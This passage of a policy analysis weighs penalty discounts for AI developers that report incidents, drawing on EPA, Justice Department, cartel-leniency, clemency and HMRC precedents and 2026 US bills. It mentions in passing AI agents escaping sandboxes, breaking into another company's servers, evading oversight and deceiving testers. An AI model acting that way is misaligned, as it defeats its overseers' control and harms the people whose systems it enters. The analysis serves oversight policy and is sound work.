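- it took steps to prevent a recurrence
- it had no similar violation at the same facility in the past three years, and no pattern of them across its facilities in the past five
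- the violation caused no serious harm or imminent danger, and broke no existing order or agreement
- it co-operated

A company that meets every condition except the first gets 75% off. In either case, the EPA can still collect the money the company saved, and it won't recommend criminal prosecution if the company meets the relevant conditions.

The difference between a 75% and a 100% discount gives companies a financial reason to look for violations. Under the same terms, a developer whose engineer found the parcel company break-in during a regular log review could have the whole gravity part of the penalty waived, while one whose engineer found it by chance would still owe a quarter of that part. The EPA can also take back what a company saved through a violation, so a developer could not profit from using a cheap sandbox and reporting each escape.

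The EPA's deadline is also harder to avoid than California's. The 21 days start when any employee has an objectively reasonable basis to believe that a violation may have occurred. If the developer's staff had dismissed an alert about the agent, the 21 days could have started with the alert rather than when a manager accepted what it meant.

The second condition would cause trouble for AI, however. If a law required developers to monitor their agents, they would get no discount for reporting what the monitoring found. A legislature that wanted to require monitoring and still reward reporting would have to drop the condition or offer a smaller discount in those cases.

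Companies have used the policy widely. EHS Daily Advisor, a trade publication, quotes EPA figures showing that nearly 28,000 facilities made disclosures between 1995 and 2020, or roughly 1,100 a year. EPA's *FY25 Annual Report Enforcement and Compliance* (2026) counts 538 disclosures and agreements with new owners, covering 957 facilities. These totals don't show how many companies would have made disclosures without a discount.

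Enforcement seems to prompt some disclosures. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. The first finding may overstate the effect of enforcement, because regulators tend to pursue facilities that have more violations to disclose. But it is consistent with the vitamin case, in which a discount worked on a company that already felt watched.

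The evidence that the policy brings in serious cases is weaker. Among those 28,000 facilities, the EPA refused a discount because of serious harm or imminent danger fewer than a dozen times. One refusal followed a release that forced people to leave their homes, and another followed an employee's death. The EPA may have applied the exclusion sparingly, or companies with serious cases may have seen no point in applying. Either way, nearly all the disclosures that earned credit involved violations that the EPA did not treat as seriously harmful. The agency has also automated much of the process so that companies can quickly resolve more routine violations.

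Excluding serious incidents from the discount might be acceptable for AI if the aim is to learn from near misses. It would be a poor way to find out about the worst incidents, because developers have the most to hide in those cases and would get no discount for reporting them.

### Whether companies that confess improve

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) asked whether a company's confession is a reliable sign that it polices itself. They studied regulated American companies that voluntarily disclosed violations and committed to self-policing. These companies later complied better and improved their environmental performance. Regulators also scrutinized them less, which Toffel and Short considered justified by the improvement.

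An earlier version of the research reached a more cautious conclusion. On average, facilities that committed to police themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. But in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short found strong evidence of this only among facilities with clean records, not among those with worse records, which a regulator would most like to change.

The companies chose whether to disclose, so the discount may not have caused the improvement. A manager who has decided to clean up a plant might disclose old violations as part of the same effort, and the plant would have improved anyway. Fewer inspections could also make a company look more compliant, because inspectors record fewer violations when they visit less often. The drop in toxic releases is better evidence, provided the facilities did not just record fewer of them.

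If AI developers behaved similarly, a regulator could reasonably scrutinize a careful developer slightly less after it reported an escape, but it would be unwise to do the same for one with a history of ignoring alerts. Because there are so few frontier developers, one wrong judgement could leave a large part of the industry with little scrutiny.

### Corporate crime and export controls

On 10 March 2026, the Justice Department adopted its first department-wide leniency policy for corporate crime. Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* explains that it covers all 93 US Attorneys' offices and every division except antitrust, which keeps its own programme. Insurance Journal's *DOJ Urges Companies to Report Criminal Misconduct in New Nationwide Policy* (2026) reports that the policy was partly a response to criticism that the benefits of co-operating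 had been inconsistent.

Baker McKenzie's *United States DOJ increases certainty for companies disclosing wrongdoing* (2026) and A&O Shearman's *US DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy* describe three levels of leniency:

| What the company did | What it can expect |
|---|---|
| Met all the criteria, including a voluntary report, full co-operation and prompt repair | No criminal charges |
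| Co-operated and repaired the problem, but its report did not count as voluntary or there were aggravating factors | Usually an agreement not to prosecute, lasting less than three years, with no outside monitor and a penalty 50% to 75% lower |
| Met neither standard | Possibly a lower fine |

The policy makes leniency more uniform across the country but less certain at the second level. Mondaq's *One Policy for All* notes that the discount at that level used to be an automatic 75%, whereas prosecutors can now choose anything from 50% to 75%. A company that needs a discount above 60% to report, as in one of the earlier examples, could no longer be sure of getting one. Baker McKenzie also warns that an appendix of factors qualifies the policy's fairly simple wording.

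The department has already used the policy to decline to prosecute a company that disclosed foreign bribery. One case is not enough to tell whether more companies are confessing, and less than nine months is too short to compare serious reports or later misconduct with earlier levels.

Companies that may have committed crimes by breaking export controls, the rules on selling sensitive technology abroad, must report directly to the Justice Department's National Security Division to earn credit from it, according to Particle News' *DOJ Unifies Corporate Self-Disclosure Policy Across the Department*. A report that goes only to a civil regulator, such as the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, does not qualify. A company could therefore confess promptly and in full to one part of the government and earn no credit from another. AI developers that deal with several authorities could easily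 make the same mistake.

### Why cartel members race

The Antitrust Division can grant immunity to only one company in each cartel, and the second to confess may miss it by a few hours. In the cartel that fixed the price of graphite electrodes, the first company to confess paid no criminal fine. The second paid $32.5 million, the third $110 million and the fourth $135 million.

Hammond asks his audience to picture an emergency meeting of a five-member cartel with one member absent. The absent member may have missed a plane or may be talking to prosecutors. Each of the other four knows that the first to confess will escape punishment and give prosecutors evidence against the rest.

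Staying silent is risky for a cartel member even if the authority discovers nothing by itself. Suppose each of five members has an independent 20% chance of confessing in a given year. A member that stays silent then faces a 59% chance that at least one of the other four will expose it. Once members start to suspect this, each becomes more likely to confess, which makes silence riskier still. Much of the discount's effect therefore depends on the members' suspicion of one another.

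In the laboratory, too, players who undercut the agreed price under the leniency rules usually confessed. About 70% of the time, they secretly reported the cartel in the same round to protect themselves from the fine.

A developer whose agent escapes has no partner it could betray or be betrayed by. Its rivals don't know about the escape, so they can't win immunity by reporting it. The twentyfold rise in cartel applications is therefore a poor guide to how AI developers would respond to the same offer, and the EPA's experience with companies that act alone is a better one.

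### Employees and hacked companies as rivals

A developer's own staff could supply some of the missing pressure. The Antitrust Division offers immunity to individuals who confess before their company does. Hammond gave the example of a secretary who tells the company's lawyer that her boss has been fixing prices. Even if senior managers had no part in it, the company has to hurry, because either the secretary or the boss could go to prosecutors first. Few individuals apply, but Hammond thought the offer was valuable mainly because it frightened companies into applying.

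The offer works because those employees could go to prison. An engineer who finds evidence of an escape in the logs usually faces no penalty that could be waived, but might respond to a reward. The Justice Department now pays people who report antitrust crimes up to 30% of the fine, and made its first award of $1 million in January 2026, according to Mondaq's *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement*.

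That scheme applies only to fines above $1 million, the most California can impose for one violation of its AI law. Even without the threshold, 30% of that maximum would be $300,000, which may not be enough for an engineer who could lose a highly paid job. European fines could support much larger rewards.

Rewards also need to leave the company time to investigate. Under the Justice Department's policy for corporate crime, a company can still avoid charges after a whistleblower has gone to the department if the company reports promptly and within 120 days of the whistleblower's internal report. Mondaq's *DOJ's Revised Antitrust Corporate Compliance Guidance* explains that antitrust whistleblowers who tell their company first remain eligible for a reward if they go to the Antitrust Division within 120 days. A similar rule would let an engineer report an escape to managers without giving up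 the reward, and the managers would know they had limited time to report it themselves.

A company that an agent has broken into can also compete with the developer to report the incident first, as Hugging Face did when it disclosed a break-in before OpenAI did. But victims can report only what they notice, and the parcel company in the earlier example noticed nothing. This rivalry therefore mostly speeds up reports of incidents that were likely to come out anyway.

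A developer's choice would be closer to a cartel member's if another company shared responsibility for the incident. For example, a contractor might have built the faulty sandbox, and both companies could be fined for the escape. If the regulator offered immunity only to the first to report, each company would have to worry that the other would report first.

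## Who can promise leniency and whether the promise is believed

The promise of a reduced penalty affects whether a developer reports an incident only if someone has the power to grant the reduction and the developer expects them to keep their word. The British Crown and the American President have the widest powers of clemency, but those powers don't cover most fines for AI incidents.

### Whether the prerogative reaches a company's fine

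The Royal prerogative of mercy applies after a criminal conviction, according to *Assisting the Royal Prerogative of Mercy* (2021), a policy of the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice.

The *Remission of Penalties Act 1859*, which is still in force, has a similar limit. It lets the Crown cancel all or part of any sum imposed "as a penalty or forfeiture on a convicted offender", even if some of the money is due to someone else. According to the Act's original preamble, the Crown previously could not cancel a penalty due to another party unless the statute behind the penalty expressly allowed it. Parliament removed that obstacle but did not extend the power to penalties imposed without a conviction.

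The Act's wording does not exclude companies, and British courts can convict and fine them, so the Crown could probably reduce a company's criminal fine. If Parliament let an AI regulator impose civil fines, ministers probably could not use the prerogative to reduce them, because there would be no conviction to pardon.

Parliament can create a separate power for civil fines, as it has for tax. Section 102 of the *Taxes Management Act 1970* lets HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, reduce any penalty at its discretion, or cancel it entirely even after a court has given judgment. This is the closest British equivalent to clemency for a developer's fine, but HMRC seldom considers using it. According to the manual page HMRC's *Penalties*, senior officers may reduce a final penalty on three grounds:

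- HMRC's own mistakes or delays contributed to the size of the penalty
- paying it would cause genuine and absolute hardship
- the circumstances are exceptional, for example because the penalty is wholly disproportionate to the offence

None of these rewards a taxpayer for coming forward. HMRC gives credit for that earlier, when it calculates the penalty.

Customs officials once had similar powers. Under section 152 of the *Customs and Excise Management Act 1979*, they could reduce or cancel a fine after judgment and order a prisoner's early release. Parliament repealed both powers in 2005, the year it gave courts the main role in rewarding prisoners who inform. Officials may still return seized goods and "compound" an offence, which means accepting a payment instead of prosecuting.

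Section 152 also applies to many export-control and sanctions rules. A developer that illegally exported controlled technology might therefore be able to settle its case, but customs officials could not use the section to cancel a fine a court had already imposed.

### What American officials can forgive

The President can pardon only federal offences. In March 2025, President Trump pardoned a company, HDR Global Trading, which owns the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. It had pleaded guilty to violating a federal anti-money-laundering law, and prosecutors said it had only pretended to leave the US market. A judge fined it $100 million and gave it 60 days to pay. According to The Intercept's *Trump Just Pardoned … a Corporation?* (2025), the pardon came hours before the deadline.

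Scholars told The Intercept that Trump appeared to have acted within his powers when he pardoned BitMEX, although they knew of no earlier full pardon for a company. Presidents had cancelled companies' fines since the 19th century, and Richard Nixon had commuted a company's sentence. But under an 1877 Supreme Court ruling, the President cannot refund money that has reached the Treasury unless Congress permits it. If BitMEX had paid its $100 million fine promptly, the pardon would not have recovered the money.

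Congress can give other officials the power to cancel fines. In 1797 it authorised the Treasury Secretary to cancel certain shipping and customs penalties if the offender had acted without "wilful negligence" or fraudulent intent. The US Supreme Court upheld a later version of this power in *The Laura* (1885). A corporation's steamboat had carried more passengers than its inspection certificate allowed, and the law let anyone sue for the resulting penalties and keep the money. Norman Pollock sued for $5,661, but the Secretary cancelled the penalties before the trial.

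Pollock argued that only the President could cancel a penalty. The Court disagreed, mainly because officials had been cancelling penalties under Acts of Congress for nearly a century. Pollock also lost his claim to the money, because Congress had made such claims subject to the Secretary's decision until a court ruled on them. He was trying to collect a statutory penalty, not compensation for an injury, so the case does not show that an official could cancel a victim's claim for damages.

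If Congress created federal fines for AI incidents, it could therefore let an agency head reduce them. The Court also conceded, without deciding the point, that the President may cancel federal fines "of every description". If that is right, the President could forgive a civil fine, which the British prerogative probably does not cover.

### Claims that survive a pardon

Suppose that a federal court convicts the developer after the break-in at the parcel company, that California and the European Commission seek penalties under their own laws, and that the parcel company sues for damages.

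| Claim against the developer | Who could reduce it | Effect of a presidential pardon |
|---|---|---|
| Federal criminal fine | The President | Cancels whatever the developer has not yet paid |
| California civil penalty | The state attorney general, through a settlement | None |
| EU fine | The European Commission | None |
| Damages | The parcel company, through a settlement | None |

Trump could not pardon his own company, the Trump Organization, because its convictions for tax fraud and business records crimes were under state law. Three states and the EU set the fines for failing to report AI incidents, so the President cannot forgive them. A presidential pardon would not end California's lawsuit against OpenAI either, because the state brought it under its own civil laws.

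Clemency can still leave victims worse off. Around the time of the BitMEX pardon, Trump released Ozy Media, an online outlet that had collapsed amid fraud allegations, from paying fines or restitution, the money a criminal court orders an offender to pay victims. In an August report, the House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) estimated that Trump's clemency had cost victims nearly $1.7 billion, but that figure includes fines, which normally go to the government.

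### The case for leaving officials free to decide

Herbert Gladstone opposed fixed rules for mercy because every case is different. According to the Law Gazette, he told Parliament that a minister must weigh the offender's motive, premeditation, state of mind and character, among many other things.

AI incidents may vary just as much. If a fixed rule halves the fine for any developer that reports within three days of discovering an incident, a developer that found an escape in a routine check gets the same discount as one that reported only because a journalist had called. A developer could also delay the meeting at which it officially "discovers" what its engineers already suspect. An official with discretion could refuse leniency in both cases, but a fixed rule can exclude them only if its author foresaw them.

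Fixed rules can also penalise honest companies. HMRC's *Reform of behavioural penalties* (2025), a summary of consultation responses, reports that several respondents warned against rigid or automated decisions. They wanted officers to be free to recognise taxpayers who co-operated but disagreed with HMRC on a technical question. Similarly, a developer could dispute whether its agent deceived anyone while handing over all the evidence an investigator needed.

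Discretion does not reliably prevent manipulation, though. John Haase and Paul Bennett deceived a judge and a Home Secretary who were free to refuse them. An official can reject a dishonest report only after noticing the dishonesty, and has to detect it from much the same evidence as someone applying a fixed rule.

### After the official has the report

An uncertain reduction in penalty must be larger than a certain one to have the same effect. Leniency applications from cartel members rose sharply after the American authorities made immunity automatic in 1993, although the authorities changed other rules at the same time. The prisoner LVM's failed court case shows how hard it can be to persuade officials to give credit for secret help they never saw.

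Before a developer reports an incident, the official wants the information and has a reason to sound generous. Once the report arrives, the official has the information whether or not he or she reduces the penalty, and a large fine may be more popular with the public. The main practical reason left to keep the promise is that breaking it would discourage future reports.

An official has more reason to keep a promise of leniency if other developers will find out how the official treated this one. There are few frontier developers, so news of a broken promise would probably spread quickly. But serious incidents may be rare, and an official who expects to leave office before the next one has less to lose by breaking a promise. A newly elected minister or attorney general might also reject a predecessor's informal promises.

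Officials sometimes keep their side of a bargain when refusing would be easier. Michael Howard released Haase and Bennett despite the likely outcry, because the judge had intended them to serve less time than the sentences he announced. A developer's lawyer would still prefer a promise that didn't depend on the officeholder's character.

Courts may offer little help if an official refuses to grant promised leniency. In the US Supreme Court case *Dorsheimer v. United States* (1868), a tax collector and two informers sought half of about $220,000 from the government. The Court held that Congress had left it to the Treasury Secretary to decide whether to cancel penalties, with no appeal to any court. If Congress used similar wording for AI fines, a developer might have no way to challenge a broken promise.

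### Mercy for favoured companies

Critics of the BitMEX pardon feared that officials would use such a power to help industries they liked. Rick Claypool of the consumer group Public Citizen said the Trump administration had already halted or dropped 14 cases against cryptocurrency companies. He expected the pardon to encourage other companies facing federal enforcement to lobby for the same treatment. Frank Bowman, a law professor, was less troubled by a pardon for a corporation than by what he saw as a pattern of pardoning corporate offenders without seriously considering the merits.

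The House Democrats go further, alleging that clemency now depends on a willingness to pay for access to the President and his associates. They contrast this with the Justice Department's Office of the Pardon Attorney, which traditionally looked for remorse, rehabilitation and paid restitution. They are Trump's political opponents, and their claim about motives is harder to establish than how much money offenders no longer have to pay.

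If developers thought, even wrongly, that political contacts decided who received leniency, they would have more reason to hire lobbyists than to report incidents. They would expect little credit for a candid report if they were out of favour, and might expect forgiveness without reporting anything if they were well connected. Nothing in The Intercept's account suggests that BitMEX had reported itself.

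Favouritism would also weaken deterrence. The Hill's opinion piece *Trump makes history by pardoning a corporation* cites a 1999 Justice Department memorandum that described deterrence "on a massive scale" as a benefit of prosecuting corporations. A company that expects a pardon has less to fear from prosecution and so less reason to prevent the offence.

### HMRC's published ranges

HMRC gives its officers some discretion but publishes the limits in advance. A company that understates its tax must pay what it owes and may also face a penalty, which is a percentage of the missing tax. HMRC's *Penalties for inaccuracies in returns and documents*, last updated in April 2025, sets out the current ranges:

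| Cause of the error | Maximum penalty | Minimum if the disclosure is unprompted | Minimum if it is prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake despite reasonable care | None | None | None |
| Carelessness | 30% | 0% | 15% |
| Deliberate error | 70% | 20% | 35% |
| Deliberate error that the taxpayer also hid | 100% | 30% | 50% |

A disclosure is unprompted if the taxpayer makes it before having any reason to believe that HMRC has discovered the error or is about to. An officer then scores its quality, with up to 30% for telling HMRC what went wrong, 40% for helping to work out the amount and 30% for giving access to records. A full score earns the minimum penalty. The manual page HMRC's *Penalties for Inaccuracies* gives the formula:

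penalty rate = maximum − (maximum − minimum) × quality score

In HMRC's example, a customer carelessly understated tax by £3,000 and admitted it only after HMRC had found the error. The officer scored the disclosure at 70%, so the penalty rate was 30% − (15% × 0.7), or 19.5% of the £3,000, which came to £585. Another officer might have given a different score, but the penalty could only have been between £450 and £900, whereas a prisoner who asks for special remission has no such limits.

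Under HMRC's test, OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face might count as prompted, because the victim had made the incident public several days earlier. Anthropic's report of the false police tip would more easily count as unprompted. If a regulator used HMRC's ranges and judged the failure careless, Anthropic could avoid a fine.

HMRC also offers some protection from bad publicity. It may publish the names of taxpayers who deliberately got their tax wrong, but not if they earned the maximum reduction in their penalty. A similar rule might appeal to a developer that feared losing customers more than paying a fine, although it would keep those customers from learning about a deliberate failure.

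The ranges may still reward early confession too little. A taxpayer who co-operates fully after a prompt gets half off the maximum penalty in every category. Suppose a company has deliberately underpaid its tax by £1 million. The minimum penalty is £200,000 if it confesses unprompted and £350,000 if it waits and then co-operates fully once HMRC finds the error. Looking only at the penalty, the company does better to wait unless it thinks the chance of discovery is above about 57%. Waiting also lets it keep the unpaid tax for longer. A regulator that was very lenient towards late reports of AI incidents would give developers the same reason to wait.

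### Whether taxpayers can rely on the ranges

The 2025 consultation found less certainty than the table suggests. Many respondents wanted a clearer line between prompted and unprompted disclosures, and some complained of inconsistency when HMRC had sent a "nudge" letter encouraging people to check their tax. Many thought a fixed discount for unprompted disclosure would be simpler, with suggestions ranging from 30% to 50%.

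HMRC also usually limits the discount if a disclosure takes three years or more, so the minimum penalty for an unprompted careless error rises from zero to 10%. Several respondents noted that this limit comes from HMRC policy, not legislation. LITRG, a British group that represents taxpayers on low incomes, objected to it on principle and warned that it could damage trust. An AI regulator that put its discount only in guidance could change it just as easily, so developers would have more reason to rely on a discount set out in statute.

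The UK Government now wants to widen the gap between the penalties for correcting a tax error and for ignoring it. It published draft legislation on 13 July 2026, in HMRC's *Modernising the correction of errors* (2026). The explanatory note, HMRC's *Correction of Errors* (2026), states that a taxpayer who becomes aware of an error would have to take reasonable steps to correct it or tell HMRC. HMRC would treat a failure to do so as deliberate, even if the original error was careless. On £1 million of missing tax, ignoring a careless error would raise the maximum penalty from £300,000 to £700,000.

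Draft HMRC rules due to start in April 2028 would remove the penalty for a careless error that a taxpayer discloses unprompted, according to Financial News' *Draft HMRC rules would treat known tax errors left unfixed as deliberate* (2026). HMRC could also send a notice requiring a taxpayer to check a suspected error and correct it or explain why no correction is needed. An AI regulator could use a similar notice to make developers check their logs for a known sandbox flaw. This would uncover some incidents that developers had avoided looking for and that a duty to report known incidents would miss.

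The published ranges may encourage disclosure, but HMRC's figures do not show how much. Taxpayers made about 180,000 amendments that increased the tax due on their Self Assessment returns for 2023–24. HMRC also estimates that 31% of these returns contain errors that leave tax undeclared. Many of those taxpayers may not know about their errors, and some who amended their returns would have done so without a discount.

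### Criteria, reasons and judicial review

Published criteria can reduce uncertainty without removing discretion. The Government of Canada says its version of the prerogative expressly covers fines, penalties and forfeitures owed to the Crown. Ministers there have published guidelines on using it, but the government's *Royal Prerogative of Mercy* states that rigid criteria must not bind their decisions. A developer that read similar guidelines would know what an official planned to consider, but not how large a reduction in penalty to expect.

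Written reasons would let a developer check whether an official had considered all the help it gave. HMRC tells taxpayers how it worked out a penalty and lets them appeal. If a regulator published its reasons, other developers could use them to predict its next decision. But even an anonymous summary might identify the company.

Another safeguard is advice from an independent body. When considering mercy, British ministers can refer a question about a conviction to the CCRC, and must treat its answer as conclusive. A comparable body for AI incidents could inspect a developer's logs before an official granted a discount. It might have found the dismissed alert in the parcel company case. Its findings would also make it harder for a minister to justify favouring a company.

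Judicial review would help less, because it comes after the developer has handed over its information. British courts can review refusals of mercy and HMRC's refusals to cancel penalties, but, as in Damien Page's case, they look for legal mistakes and do not choose the discount. Review is more useful when the criteria are public, because a court can compare the decision with them.

A statute could give a developer firmer protection by guaranteeing a minimum discount on penalties for a full, unprompted report, with a right of appeal if the regulator refused the discount. The regulator would still have to judge whether the report was complete, but could not withdraw the discount simply because it now had the information. The statute could let officials give a larger discount for exceptional help, up to a published limit that would also cap what they could give a favoured company.

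## Proposals and conditions for protecting developers that report

Members of Congress introduced two bills in 2026 that would create a national duty to report AI incidents. One would keep a developer's report out of court. The other's reporting provisions offer developers no reduced penalty or protection for reporting. In December, the White House also told federal agencies to look for ways to protect companies that volunteer information about cyber threats.

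Neither bill seems to have become law. In mid-November, *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) still described a federal reporting regime as something Congress could plausibly create. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bills it has not passed by then will lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### A report that stays out of court

The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, which Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced in the U.S. House in June 2026, would give developers seven days to notify the Secretary of Commerce once they know or reasonably believe that a reportable incident has happened. The Secretary would decide which models and developers to cover, based on the risk they could pose to national security or public safety.

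Developers would have to report much more than the state laws require. They would have to report a model that tries to evade human oversight, get around safeguards or gain access to systems without permission, even if it harms nobody. They would not have to report behaviour that appears only because testers set out to provoke it, if the model is not in public use and the behaviour does not suggest that it would act the same way in public use.

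The parcel company break-in happened during an ordinary programming test, so the developer would have to report it if the Secretary had put its model on the list. The report would have to describe any safeguard failure the developer knew about, which should include the alert that staff dismissed. The developer would also have to send updates as it learned more. The drawback of such a wide duty is the number of reports it could require, since OpenAI might have had to report most of the 80 or more times it lost control of its agents.

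The bill also covers some near misses. A developer must report a serious incident that didn't happen but was reasonably likely to, if only luck, an outsider's actions or a user's lack of skill prevented it. Suppose a faulty sandbox gives an agent a route into a power company's control system, and nothing happens only because the company has switched the system off for maintenance. The developer would probably have to report that.

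This clause would not apply if the developer's own safeguards had helped prevent the incident, although an attempted break-in might still count under the main duty. Officials would therefore hear less about near misses that show which safeguards work. A developer that wanted to avoid reporting would also have a reason to claim one of its safeguards had helped.

In return for these reports, Moran's bill includes the kind of use restriction that the state laws lack. Nobody could use the report, or material the developer created solely to prepare it, in a civil, criminal or administrative case against that developer. Federal, state and local governments could not use the information in it to regulate the developer or take enforcement action. There are three exceptions:

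- officials may use the information to respond to a danger to national security or public safety
- officials may use it to enforce the reporting rules, for example by showing that the developer reported late
- anyone may hold the developer liable on the basis of information they obtained independently of the report

The restriction mentions cases against the developer but not against its managers, so a prosecutor could apparently use a report against a manager. This could matter a lot, because executives often decide whether their company reports.

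Confidentiality would also have limits. The bill would exempt reports from public-records requests, but the Secretary would have to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours about any incident that poses an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. A developer that feared bad publicity would have to consider the chance of a leak.

The maximum fine is $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. In setting a fine, the Secretary must consider factors such as the gravity of the violation, how blameworthy the developer was, its record, any good-faith effort to comply and "any other mitigating factor". The bill sets fines only for breaking the reporting rules, not for the incident itself, so a developer that reported properly would have no fine for these factors to reduce.

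The bill instead relies on large fines for concealing incidents. In the earlier example, with $50 million of follow-on costs and a 20% chance of detection, reporting was cheaper than silence only if the fine for a concealed incident exceeded $200 million. California's $1 million maximum is far below that, but a fine of $2 million a day would reach $200 million after 100 days.

### Whether protected reports would hide misconduct

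A use restriction could protect a developer from consequences it deserves. If the developer in the example reported the break-in under Moran's bill, the Secretary would keep the report confidential, and the bill doesn't require anyone to tell the parcel company. The parcel company could still sue on independent evidence, but it might never learn that it had a reason to.

A developer could also put everything it knew into a report as soon as it expected trouble. If a state attorney general later sued, the developer could argue that investigators had learned each fact from the report. The bill preserves liability based on independent information but does not specify who must prove that the information was independent.

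The protection bans only the use of material created solely for the report. It does not cover logs, monitor alerts and engineers' messages, which exist before the report is written. A plaintiff or an attorney general who knew about the incident could still demand them from the developer. If the developer would have stayed silent without the protection, the attorney general loses nothing, because there would have been no report to use.

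The objection is more convincing for serious misconduct. The waiver for American pilots excludes crimes, accidents and people with a recent violation, but Moran's bill has no such exclusions, so it would protect a report about a reckless test as fully as one about an honest mistake. Congress could address much of the objection by requiring developers to notify victims and by withdrawing protection from reports that developers knew were false or seriously incomplete.

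The ban on using reports to regulate a developer is harder to justify. Governments want incident reports partly to see where new rules are needed. Under this clause, a developer could challenge a new requirement by claiming that officials had based it on the developer's own report. Officials would then have to show that they were responding to a danger to national security or public safety.

### Fines without a discount

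The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte of California introduced in the U.S. House in July, would give developers a 72-hour deadline to report safety incidents. They would report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security through a confidential channel that the public could also use.

The bill takes the term "critical safety incident" from the state laws, but it counts the theft of a model's weights or a developer's loss of control of a model even if no one is killed or injured. It does not define loss of control. An agent that leaves its sandbox and logs in to another company's server seems to fit, so the developer in the example would probably have to report the break-in.

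State attorneys general could sign up to receive these reports. They could also sue developers for up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. The bill's section on reporting does not restrict how attorneys general use a report, and it gives developers no credit for reporting.

The same section requires large developers to comply with their own safety frameworks. If the developer in the example had promised to investigate every monitor alert, its report about the dismissed alert could go directly to an official who can sue over the broken promise. The section does little to discourage the developer from leaving the alert out of its report, because the ban on misleading statements covers the reports that developers publish about new models, not incident reports. General federal law on false statements to the government would still apply.

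The FRONTIER Act would make concealment riskier by requiring developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed outside assessor. The assessor could see unredacted records and question staff, and would report to the Under Secretary at least every six months. While reviewing the developer's safety systems in general, the assessor might well find a break-in or a dismissed alert in the logs.

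Moran's bill would make a candid report less dangerous to the developer, and Obernolte's would make it more likely that somebody finds what the developer left out. Neither bill would do both, but Congress could combine them.

### What the White House has offered

In October, the White House's AI task force called disclosure a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

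By November, the task force was discussing legal protection, though apparently for critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, rather than AI developers. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) reports that members considered how to help these providers report attacks "without fear of legal consequences". Standards for AI developers to report safety incidents were a separate item.

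*White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, from the software vendor Emergent, describes a recommendation that agencies limit AI companies' liability for 12 months. But EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) points out that Reuters described a discussion of possible approaches, not a new legal protection.

A memo on 7 December then told federal agencies to "immediately review their existing policies and authorities" on cybersecurity incidents and to encourage voluntary sharing (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). According to *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (Stan, 2026), agencies have a year to propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting can bring, including for incidents that companies have no duty to disclose. Companies would still have to fix the flaws they report.

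Under the memo, an AI developer that reports before the agencies act cannot know what protection it will receive. The agencies can waive their own penalties, but they cannot stop California or the parcel company from suing, or the European Commission from imposing a fine. The memo also covers cybersecurity, so it might not help a developer whose model deceived its testers without breaking into anything.

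The word "voluntary" is another difficulty, because an agency that took the task force's October statement literally could decide that no AI developer's report was voluntary. The agencies will also have to decide whether the protection covers a company whose own agent carried out the attack, or only companies that were attacked.

Congress gave companies firmer protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which limits their liability for sharing certain information about cyber threats. That law is due to expire on 11 December 2026, according to EconoTimes.

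### Protection as part of a larger system

Of GovAI's seven recommendations, only the proposed pilot of safe harbours would make reporting less risky for developers. The others would mostly add to developers' obligations. GovAI would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, rules on which data developers must preserve, and checks that developers carry out repairs and share what they learn.

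The remaining recommendation is to make it easier to trace an agent to the company that runs it, which would reduce the need for leniency. In the earlier example where concealment doubled the fine and there were no follow-on costs, a 20% chance of detection meant the discount had to exceed 60%. If tracing raised the chance to 50%, silence would cost as much on average as reporting, even without a discount.

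Independent investigation matters because a developer can meet its legal duty without anyone learning much. According to GovAI, OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, but the EU rules did not require an outside investigation. The state laws have a similar gap. LaRoche (2026) observes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that they do not specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence developers must keep.

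The Frontier Model Forum puts more weight on protection because it expects companies to share less if they fear penalties or lawsuits. GovAI's package is better for the public because developers would get both protection and duties that let outsiders check their reports.

### Conditions for a discount

A remission scheme for AI incidents could combine these proposals with published ranges like HMRC's. Suppose a statute sets a $10 million fine for the failure that caused an incident and makes the maximum discount depend on when the developer reports.

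| When the developer reports | Largest discount |
|---|---|
| Within 3 days of discovery | 80% |
| After 3 days but within 30 | 60% |
| After 30 days, but before outsiders know | 40% |
| After outsiders know | 10% |

An independent inspector scores how complete the report is, and the developer receives that percentage of the largest discount the report could have earned. For example, a report that could have earned an 80% discount earns 40% if it scores 50%. A developer that knowingly leaves out a serious fact, or hides the incident until outsiders expose it, receives no discount and pays an extra $50 million.

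The time limit should run from when any employee has good reason to suspect an incident, as it does under the EPA's policy for polluters. Three days is too short for a full investigation, so the developer could send a brief first report and complete it within 60 days. The inspector would score the final version.

The inspector must read the developer's records as well as the report, so there must be a rule on which logs and messages developers keep. A developer with missing records should receive a lower score, because otherwise deleting a log would be safer than handing it over.

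The developer should receive the discount only after it has warned the victim and the inspector has checked the repair. The FAA took Southwest Airlines' word that it was complying with a safety order, but an AI regulator could rerun the same test in the repaired sandbox.

Repeated failures should not earn credit, but the scheme needs to define a repeat carefully. If every incident after the first counted as a repeat, a developer that searched its old logs and found 80 escapes would receive one discount and 79 full fines, and would have been much better off not searching. The scheme could treat incidents with the same cause as one failure if the developer found and reported them together, and refuse credit only if the problem returned after the developer said it had fixed it.

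Excluding reckless failures is harder. Thallam argues that the recent incidents came from faulty testing environments, and that following years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented them. If so, excluding every developer that fell short of those standards would leave few incidents eligible for a discount. A narrower rule would exclude a developer only if its managers knew a basic safeguard was missing and ran the test anyway.

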